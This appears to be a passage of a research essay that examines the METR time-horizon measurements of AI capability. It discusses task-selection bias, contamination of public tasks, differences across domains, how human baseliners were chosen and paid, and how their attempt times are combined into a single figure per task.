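A larger suite would reduce the noise, but it would not remove bias in the choice of tasks. One source of such bias is the need for automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators rely on tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, which tilts benchmarks toward well-defined tasks and away from the messier work of real jobs. Models are also likely to be better at such tasks, because AI companies train them with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer.

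Task writers also have a reason to prefer tasks that the next few models might solve. Writing a task and timing people on it costs money, and a task that every model passes, or that no model will pass for years, doesn't help distinguish current models. Among the longest tasks, this would favor work that is unusually easy for AI given how long it takes people.

Suppose task builders prefer tasks that models can do, so that a model succeeds on 50% of the eight-hour software tasks they choose but would succeed on only 30% of all such tasks. With β equal to 1, its horizon is eight hours on the chosen tasks and 3.4 hours on a random sample. If the builders had no such preference when they chose the short tasks, the full difference of 1.2 doublings would appear as extra growth and steepen the trend. This argument rests on incentives, not on documented practice at METR, which attributed its January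 changes to quality checks and the need for more long tasks. The opposite bias is also possible, because an evaluator worried about running out of hard tasks might look for work that models are known to do badly.

AI companies can also affect the trend through their choice of training data. The HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that the tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. A company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate similar problems and train on them without seeing METR's own. The essay doesn't accuse any company of doing this, but argues that companies already train heavily on these skills for commercial reasons, so the chart tracks the work they are concentrating on and may be a poor guide to other work. If so, the gains on METR's tasks are real, but the trend is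 steeper than it would be on a broader selection.

### Tasks that models may have seen

Contamination is a narrower problem than targeted training because it involves only the test tasks. METR reports that in TH1.1, statements and solutions are public for one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. These make up 15% of the suite, and each public copy includes a request not to train on it. The public share of HCAST is 18%, far below the share that Witkin considers at risk in the first suite.

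Removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is almost three quarters of a doubling, or over three months of progress at the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days.

METR traced the drop to RE-Bench by comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 task by task. Opus 4.5 had already passed 28 of the 34 public tasks on every attempt, so Opus 4.6 could improve on only six. Four of these were RE-Bench problems, where success rates rose from 0% to 100%, from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86% and from 50% to 100%. Success on an HCAST task that involves finding the formula behind a set of data rose from 0% to 83%, and success on the sixth task stayed at 0%.

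Either memorization or a new skill could explain a jump from 0% to 100% on a public task. Besides Anthropic's denial, METR points to the model's record on similar work. RE-Bench problems require optimization, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimization tasks that Anthropic describes in the model's documentation. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a single horizon.

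The private-only calculation cannot settle whether contamination raised Opus 4.6's horizon, because removing the public tasks also removes all of RE-Bench, a type of work in which the model excels. Its horizon would fall even if it had never seen any of the problems. A better test would pair each public task with a private one of the same type and length and compare success rates. But it would detect only memorization, since training on similar problems would raise scores on both. Most other models' horizons changed little when the public tasks were removed, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the trend up to 2025.

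### The longer tasks of November 2026

By January 2026, METR had said that TH1.1 had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Its update of November 20 extends the measurements with a new suite, TH2. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include some with much longer estimated human times than before, as well as more open-ended ones, a few of which require judgment in AI research. Kinniment and colleagues present the results as evidence about capabilities that could speed up AI research and development, and say in the title of their post that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

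Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the best models. Progress therefore looks about twice as fast as in the first paper, which found a doubling time of seven months, but slower than in METR's TH1.1 estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. Neither comparison isolates a change in the pace of AI progress, because the starting dates, models and tasks all differ.

Longer tasks were necessary because a suite that the best models mostly pass cannot measure their further progress. But if a trend line joins TH1.1 horizons for older models to TH2 horizons for newer ones, any difference in level between the two suites distorts the slope. Suppose TH2 puts the newest models' horizons 55% higher than an equally demanding extension of TH1.1 would, which is as much as GPT-5's horizon rose between TH1 and TH1.1. With one year of data, a true doubling time of 4.4 months would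 then appear as 3.6 months. With two years of data, an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of 4.0 months.

The error could also make progress look slower. If models find open-ended tasks harder than well-specified tasks of the same length, adding long open-ended tasks would give the newest models lower horizons than adding more long tasks of the old kind. Running the same models on both suites would show the size and direction of the difference, as it did in January. The comparison works best for models of middling ability, which fail many TH1.1 tasks but can pass some of the longer ones. For the strongest models, the TH1.1 horizon is too uncertain to serve as a standard.

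## How results differ between kinds of work

A time horizon is specific to the set of tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) acknowledged that even the move from TH1 to TH1.1 slightly changed "the quantity being estimated". Both suites consist of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, but forecasters often apply the time-horizon trend to much broader kinds of work, such as office jobs or AI research as a whole.

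Whether forecasters can apply METR's trend to another field depends on both how long horizons are in that field and how fast they double. Suppose horizons there are 50 times shorter than on METR's tasks but double at the same pace. The field is then log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings behind, which is a little over three years if horizons double every seven months and about 20 months if they double every 3.6 months. Forecasters can correct for this gap. If horizons in the other field also double more slowly, the gap widens every year, and METR's doubling time is of little use there.

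### Horizons from public benchmark scores

The first broad test was METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). METR ran almost no new experiments for the paper and instead chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and at least a rough indication of how long the tasks take people.

Some benchmarks report results for single tasks, or separately for easy, medium and hard ones, which is enough to fit both the horizon h and the slope β. Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which various combinations of h and β could produce. For these, METR fixed β at 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one. This β is measured per doubling of task length, so each doubling divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With natural logarithms, as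 in the earlier success-curve formula, the same slope is about 0.87.

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28. When β is that low, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed, so a time horizon is not very meaningful.

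As a check, METR applied the shortcut to its own suite, using only overall scores. The horizons differed from the original ones by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. But that suite is where the value of 0.6 comes from. On a benchmark with a different slope, the shortcut can distort the doubling time. If all tasks have about the same length and a model's odds of success grow by a factor r, the horizon grows by

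ln(r)/β doublings

If the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the odds of success quadruple. Assuming a β of 0.6, that means the horizon doubles every 5.2 months, but if the true β is 1.2, it doubles only every 10.4 months. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The true β there is much higher than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 made progress look too fast.

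### Similar rates at very different levels

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest math, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Mathematics gave a similar result to software. On mock versions of the AIME, a US high school competition, the horizon doubled about every three months. This figure depends heavily on how METR set the human times. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted the times for the chance that a strong student solves each question, from 98% on the first to 10% on the last. If the adjustment divides time by success rate, as it does for another benchmark in the study, a question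 that takes about 24 minutes becomes a four-hour task.

With the adjustment, the longest question is 49 times as long as the shortest, instead of five times. In the notation used for slope errors, γ is about 2.4, so without the adjustment the doubling time would be closer to seven months than three. The adjustment is defensible, since a question that most people fail is harder than its solution time suggests. But METR did not apply it to its own suite, because many baseliners had failed for reasons that don't affect models. This difference in method makes the two trends less comparable.

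The level of the time horizon differed most for visual computer use, which METR put about two years behind software and mathematics. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots, and WebArena tests whether it can complete tasks on websites. Part of the gap may have had little to do with task length, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That would not explain the poor results on WebArena, which models can use without relying on images. The similar doubling time is less certain than the difference in level, because METR had no separate OSWorld scores by difficulty and had to assume the slope.

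Self-driving is the clearest exception in its rate of improvement. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year, at most a third of the rate for the software and mathematics group. METR used an entirely different method to measure self-driving, which may explain a small part of the difference.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and concluded that horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. It also cautioned that its benchmarks mostly cover work AI is relatively good at. They include little from management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

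### Unusual machine learning problems

WeirdML, a newer benchmark closer to METR's own field, has 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, a model must write a program that learns to recognize which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. The benchmark's creator could not afford to pay people for timed attempts, so he asked four language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores on every problem.

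On these estimates, the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval: 3.8 to 5.8 months). METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, less than a third as long.

The horizon lengths are very uncertain. Before looking at the models' answers, the creator estimated times for three problems himself. His times were about three times shorter than the original ones for the lowest score and eight times shorter for the highest. Recalibrating all the times to his estimates cut the horizons by a factor of three to eight but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. Neither version uses any timed attempts, so the agreement with METR's trend is suggestive at best.

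Human time also seems to mean different things for different tasks. When the creator fitted GPT-5's results separately by score, the horizon was shorter for high scores than for low ones. The horizons would agree if human time fully captured difficulty. A modest score and a top score could take a person equally long to reach, but the modest score may require a lot of routine code, which a model writes quickly, while the top score may depend on one good idea.

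The research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML. Models have no external tools on WeirdML, a setup that AI companies have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that it has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Even so, the result fits the view that the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was strongest where companies could train against automatic checks.

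Growth is slower still when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. In measurements from June 2026, doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, depending on the task category. Even the shortest is longer than the 207-day doubling time of METR's long-run trend. Written reasoning may therefore account for much of the growth on METR's chart, though the two sets of measurements use different tasks.

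### When longer tasks are not much harder

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This assumption barely holds for video. In the July 2025 study, METR reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this number means little because a person can skip to the relevant part. METR then considered only the length of the segments needed to answer each question. On 3,000 questions, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point per doubling of that length, and the interval included zero.

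SWE-Lancer is more surprising because its freelance programming jobs require skills close to those in METR's suite. The benchmark lists what each job paid, a possible proxy for working time, but o1's success was not significantly correlated with a job's price range. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and prefers plain success rates.

The largest study of this question covers ordinary office and professional work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what each occupation involves. They kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For each task they wrote up to two concrete examples with all the necessary information, and five of 41 models answered each example. People with relevant job experience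 estimated how long the work would take and rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success.

The models succeeded 60% of the time. At that success rate, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowers success by only 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope on METR's data and found it four times as steep. They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because tasks of a given length go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a short time. They interpret their own data as a "rising tide", in which success improves on tasks of all lengths together.

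When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, the time horizon is almost useless as a summary. The curve for all 41 models crosses 50% success at around 100 hours of human work, and would cross 80% at about three seconds if extended far below the shortest tasks. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is only four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The 41-model curve has a slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length, well under the 0.25 at which METR stops calculating horizons.

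The nearly flat slope also explains why the study's doubling time is so short. For the leading models, Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which they place at the upper end of existing estimates. The doubling time equals the drop in log odds per doubling of task length, divided by the monthly gain in log odds. If the slope were four times as steep, the same improvement in the models would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about nearly flat curves and prefer to track success rates. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, which is steady progress but less than most readers would expect from a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months.

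The slope is much flatter than METR's, and subject matter explains little of the difference. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations (0.29 per tenfold increase) is almost the same as for all occupations together (0.27). METR's very short tasks don't explain it either, since the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99 when Mertens and colleagues removed them from METR's data. Errors in the workers' time estimates flatten the curve somewhat, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Nguyen and Fithian find a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes within METR's suite, but most of the O*NET tasks are longer, taking one to ten hours.

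The format of the test is a more likely cause. The model receives everything it needs in one prompt and replies in at most 700 words, without opening files or consulting anyone. If a task takes a person two days because the information is scattered across a company, the test removes most of what made it long. METR's agents, by contrast, have to carry out all the steps, and an early mistake can ruin the result. The 700-word limit probably has the opposite effect, since it should hurt performance most on long tasks. The study is good evidence that models can write acceptable text for many kinds of job, but much weaker evidence about how well they handle long projects in those jobs.

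### Messier tasks

METR had already looked for a similar problem inside its own suite. Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a typical test problem, including novel situations, resources that can run out, real-time coordination, and tasks that come from real life. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor present.

Models did worse on messier tasks than expected from how long the tasks take humans. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. For a model with a 50% chance of success, that is equivalent to making the task almost 50% longer, assuming METR's average slope of success rate against task length.

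To compare rates of improvement, Kwa and colleagues split tasks under one hour and tasks over one hour into messier and cleaner groups. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks but rose at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. METR takes this to mean that messiness lowers success rates but leaves their rate of improvement roughly the same.

The finding of equal progress may not extend to the work that many forecasts are about, because that work is messier than any task in the suite. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even at 9, the penalty of 8 percentage points per factor would lower the success rate by about 47 points relative to the average task, reducing a 50% chance of success to about 3%. A straight line probably exaggerates the effect so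 far outside the data.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

In an essay, Ramez Naam compares the horizons that METR's curve would predict for particular models with the horizons achieved on real research work inside AI companies, using an 80% success rate. Because METR has not measured all of these models, Naam bases the predictions on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam argues that the gap is also growing, which would mean the two trends differ in slope as well as level.

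The underlying figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cover work that the company's researchers assign to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

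A logistic curve through the midpoints of the two bands gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, not far from METR's recent trends. But the best models' horizon on METR-style tasks is now about 40 hours, some 18 times as long as the October figure. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon on OpenAI's everyday research work is about 15 months behind.

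The same two curves give 80% horizons of about 13 and 16 minutes, which is hardly any growth. Much of Naam's case for a widening gap may therefore depend on the choice of success rate. The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far below the shortest band in the table. They are also sensitive to assignments no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of assignments were impossible, agents could never exceed 80%, but the 50% horizon could still grow quickly. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress at either success rate.

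Here too, averages hide large differences between tasks, even within ordinary technical work at the same company. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. If the assignments were equally long, the October slope would imply horizons that differ by a factor of about 40.

In 2025, METR wrote that it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. OpenAI's figures suggest a large difference in level and, at 50% success, a modest difference in growth rate, but they come from one company and cover seven months.

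### Judgment without fast feedback

The quality of some research work cannot be judged quickly. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's update of November 2026. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the proposals. METR's employees found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The proposals were thus judged by the needs of specialists who design evaluations for a living. It is unclear how many proposals by a competent human colleague would have met that standard, so the result is better evidence of whether METR could use the models' designs than of how far the models trail people.

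In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America does not describe those people or how METR determined the right scores. Both details matter in a field where experts often disagree.

Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is apparently lower than practical usefulness, since none of the designs was useful. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

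These ratings cannot extend the time-horizon chart because they place a model above or below a standard without measuring how its success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. A year's improvement in the ratings therefore cannot be converted into doublings of the time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

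## Whose working time is measured

A time horizon is expressed in human working time, which depends on who does the work. One small job in METR's code repository took a regular maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes. To assign a human time to a task, an evaluator must decide how skilled the person should be, how well they should know the material, which tools they should have and what they should gain by finishing quickly. Different decisions would produce a different chart, even with the same tasks and model runs.

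A better AI assistant can nearly halve the time a person needs for a task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If evaluators timed people using the latest assistants, human times would keep shrinking, and AI time horizons would seem to grow more slowly.

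*WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that people with AI help finish tasks sooner, which lowers the measured horizon of a model of given ability. METR mostly avoids this by discarding HCAST attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI tools in RE-Bench. Time in RE-Bench is fixed at eight hours, so the help instead raises the score that models have to match. Because RE-Bench tasks are all long, this mainly affects the strongest models and makes recent progress look slightly slower than it was.

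### The people METR timed

Witkin, citing METR's HCAST paper, reports that METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The baseliners typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, in the same software environment as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues write that METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating. For the very short SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees instead.

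Witkin objects that the sample is tiny and comes from a single social circle. The first paper uses 286 successful HCAST attempts, which he puts at about three per task. Excluding the 21 tasks that have only estimated times, the average is closer to four. He is right that the people sampled do not represent "humans", or even software engineers in general.

Any bias that all the baseliners share is a bigger problem than the sample size, because it would remain even if METR recruited more people from the same network. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the typical spread between people is a factor of 2.3. If 140 people with that spread were drawn at random, their average speed would typically be off by only about 7%. The error at any one task length would be larger, because fewer people worked on tasks of that length.

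The measured times are probably too short for an average engineer. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, though Kwa's January 2026 note adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. If the difference in skill has the same effect at every task length, it shifts the time-horizon estimates but doesn't change their growth rate.

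### What a slow baseliner earns

Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners, who earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Those who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, and that the chance of winning the speed bonus was too small to change this.

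Let w be the hourly rate, t the baseliner's own time, T the average time and q the chance of being the fastest. A successful attempt then pays, on average,

w·t + ½·w·T + q·w·T

Suppose the rate is $80 and the average time is four hours. The success bonus is $160 and the speed bonus $320. Someone who takes six hours instead of three earns another $240 in hourly pay. That is worth doing unless it lowers the chance of the speed bonus by more than 75 percentage points. With three or four people on a task, most don't have that much of a chance to lose. (The baseliner's own time also enters the average, which makes slowness pay slightly better still.)

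Witkin is right for a single task, but the answer changes if another task is waiting. One slow task brings in $640 in six hours, while two similar tasks finished in three hours each bring in a total of $800 in the same time, even without a speed bonus. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors who seem to have reasoned this way, saying the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, likewise writes that baseliners had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress.

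Hourly pay could also bias the slope of the trend. A baseliner who wastes five minutes on a short task earns less than $7 extra at this rate, but could add hours to a long one. If baseliners did pad their times, they probably did so more on long tasks, which would make progress look too fast. The effect on the trend's level is modest, since even a 25% increase in every time would move forecast dates by only about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month at the recent pace. A commenter under Witkin's essay suggested turning the claim into a prediction and testing it. METR or another group could give the same tasks to new people for a fixed fee.

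Incentives matter more when researchers compare models with the baseliners' success rates. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down these rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses them anyway and defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. By this method, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks.

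### People who know the code

Familiarity with a project can matter more than skill or pay. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside baseliners on issues from METR's own code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. The issues were real work that METR's staff needed done, and maintainers graded the solutions from 0 to 1, as they would when reviewing a colleague's code.

The baseliners often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase and had to ask questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project. One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. In about 30 runs, no model completed it.

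The gap shows that a task rated at one hour on METR's chart can take far less time for an experienced employee on a familiar project. Witkin treats it as evidence that METR's human times are badly inflated, but that goes too far for HCAST. METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little background knowledge, and no one has maintained one for years the way METR's staff maintain their repository.

The same experiment gives some reason to prefer the slower people's times. The table shows each model's predicted success rate on the four issues that both groups tried, calculated from the success curve with β set to 1 for simplicity.

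| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from baseliners' times | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 79% | 25% | 36 |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43 |

Scores are not quite success rates, because a solution that needed changes could earn partial credit. Even so, all three models performed about as well as expected from the baseliners' times, and far worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though from very few issues.

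*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR's chart measures the wrong thing because its baseliners lack knowledge of the particular project. Most software development relies on such knowledge, so anyone who wants to know when AI will automate programming jobs should compare AI with people who have it. The essay proposes tasks with as much context as an ordinary programming job, and baseliners who already know that context. This would be a better basis for forecasts about jobs, but it would be expensive. Kwa replied to abstractapplic that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks cost so much to create.

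METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A forecaster who cares about experienced staff would have to lower the horizon estimates. If the full factor of 5 to 18 applied to long projects, reaching any given horizon would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the recent pace.

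Newcomers probably take longer than maintainers by a smaller factor on long tasks. If a newcomer needs a fixed amount of time to learn a codebase, that time adds proportionally far more to a five-minute fix than to a week's work. Measuring in maintainers' hours would then shorten early horizons a lot and recent ones only slightly, making the trend steeper. But long projects may also require more background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much, and no one has timed newcomers and maintainers on the same week-long task.

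### Time spent reading instructions

METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent 25 to 75% of their time on short tasks learning what the task required. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding.

Suppose the recorded time for every task includes five minutes spent on instructions. A task recorded as ten minutes then contains five minutes of actual work, and one recorded as eight hours contains 475 minutes. The longer task involves 95 times as much work, although its recorded time is only 48 times as long. If horizons appear to double every seven months across this range, they double in just under six months when measured in actual work. The doubling time would be 6.5 months if instructions took 2.5 minutes, and 5.2 months if they took 7.5 minutes.

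Reading time mostly affects the trend of 2023 and 2024, when the best models' horizons were measured in minutes. For horizons between two and 40 hours, removing five minutes from every task changes the doubling time by only about 1%, so reading time can't explain the recent pace.

The overhead also matters where the trend moves from SWAA to HCAST tasks. On SWAA tasks, the clock starts only after people have read the general instructions, because even a few seconds of delay would be longer than a two-second task. HCAST times include such delays, and they come from outside contractors instead of METR's staff. If these differences double HCAST times relative to SWAA times, one of the nearly twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3 is false, and the long-run doubling time would be about 7.6 months instead of seven. The two effects of reading time therefore partly cancel over the period since 2019.

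A fixed overhead would make the curve steeper between two and 30 minutes, because a small increase in recorded time would mean a large increase in actual work. It therefore does not explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found there. An overhead that varied a lot from task to task could flatten the curve, since a ten-minute task might be a two-minute problem with long instructions.

### Annotators' guesses on SWE-bench Verified

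SWE-bench Verified, on which METR found a doubling time of about 70 days, is the hardest case to interpret because its human times differ from METR's baselines in two ways. They are guesses rather than measurements, and they assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, which METR's baseliners had not.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench horizons grow so fast because annotators underestimate how long the easiest problems take. Their published horizons can be used to test this explanation. Baseliners' times on six problems give a power law for converting annotators' times into baseliners' times, which turns 3.9 minutes into 33 minutes and two hours into 132 minutes. If the explanation is right, the SWE-bench horizons converted this way should grow at about the same rate as the horizons on METR's tasks.

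| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench, annotators' times | SWE-bench, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

With the annotators' times, the horizon grows by almost six doublings from Claude 3 Opus to o1. The conversion reduces this growth to 2.4 doublings, close to the 2.6 on METR's tasks. The large error in slope becomes roughly a difference in level, since the converted horizons, except GPT-4o's, are all 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as those on METR's tasks.

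The explanation passes the test, but the test is weak because the conversion depends heavily on four short problems, on which the baseliners' times differ by a factor of ten. Moving the average time up or down by one standard error changes the corrected doubling time from about 170 days to between 125 and 280. The horizons of the two weakest models are also shorter than any task on the benchmark, so they are extrapolations.

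Kwa and colleagues calculated the 3.9 minutes as a geometric mean for the shortest category, so it is not the annotators' own figure, either. Using eight minutes would have made the doubling time nearly 90 days instead of 70, before any correction for the baseliners' times. Other causes may have contributed too. For example, the fixes are public, and newer models might have seen more of them in training.

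Even if the conversion is right, the annotators may have been right too. If a newcomer needs about half an hour to find their way around the code, a four-minute fix would take them 33 minutes and a two-hour fix two and a half hours, which is close to what METR's baseliners recorded. METR's own maintainers were faster than contractors by an even larger factor on five-minute jobs, so familiarity alone could explain the whole discrepancy. The 70-day doubling time would then fairly measure progress when task length is counted in the working time of someone who knows the code.

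The existing data can't show whether the annotators guessed badly or guessed correctly for engineers who already know the project. METR could test this by letting engineers spend a few hours with each project and then timing them on the same six problems. If they fix the short ones in about four minutes, the annotators were right, but if they need half an hour, the guesses were wrong and the 70-day trend comes from those errors.

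### Stronger people on harder tasks

So far, the comparison has assumed that similarly skilled people worked on short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the untested concern that METR's stronger baseliners did the harder ones. This could have happened because METR tried to match people with suitable tasks and may have saved its best engineers for the most demanding. People could also abandon a task, so those who finished a long one may have been unusually capable.

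If the people who completed the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who completed the one-hour tasks, someone from the one-hour group would typically need 16 hours for a task that METR records as eight. This reverses the earlier example of a twofold error between one hour and eight. A measured doubling time of seven months would really be 5.25 months, and the trend on METR's chart would be too flat.

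Witkin expects the reverse, because he thinks specialists would shorten the measured times most on long tasks. Both arguments depend on who did which tasks, and METR's published checks do not settle the matter. Kwa and colleagues recalculated the results using only the fastest baseline on each task, and then only the slowest. They also used only baseliners whose ability they were very confident in, and found their results "largely robust" to such changes. The fastest and slowest times don't help here, because if only strong engineers completed the long tasks, even the slowest time on a long task comes from a strong engineer. The check with trusted baseliners is more informative, but it relies on METR's subjective view of their ability.

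A better test needs an anonymous identifier for the person behind each attempt, along with their specialty. Analysts could then fit

log t = d − s + e

where t is the time of one attempt, d the difficulty of the task, s the speed of the person and e random variation. People who worked on the same task reveal who is faster, and people who worked on several tasks link those comparisons together. If average speed rises with task length, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. With only about four attempts per person, estimates for individuals would be poor, but the test needs only the average speed at each length. It also needs enough overlap, because if no one did both short and long tasks, the data could not distinguish a strong group from an easy set of tasks.

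METR could fill that gap cheaply by asking people who have completed long tasks to do a dozen short ones. If they finished the short tasks in half the recorded times, METR would have reason to at least double the human times for the long tasks they completed. The true correction might be larger, since even an expert can save only a limited amount of time on a ten-minute task.

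## Turning timed attempts into one figure per task

Even well-chosen baseliners take different amounts of time on the same task, and some never finish it. The success curve uses one human time per task, so METR has to reduce these attempts to a single figure. The same attempts can produce figures that differ by a factor of two, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Five attempts at one task

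Suppose five engineers try to repair a faulty program. Three succeed, after two, four and eight hours. A fourth gives up after five hours, and the fifth submits a repair after ten hours, but it fails the tests.

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. With three of them, this is the cube root of their product:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours

The arithmetic mean of the same three times is 4.7 hours, and slow attempts raise it much more than they raise the geometric mean. If the slowest success had taken 20 hours instead of eight, the arithmetic mean would be 8.7 hours and the geometric mean only 5.4. The geometric mean better describes a typical person, but an employer who pays by the hour and wants to budget for many such repairs would need the arithmetic mean.

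In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that arithmetic means would make the averages about 25% longer. The figure follows from how much people's times differ. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the arithmetic mean of n successful attempts exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of about

e^(s²(1 − 1/n)/2)

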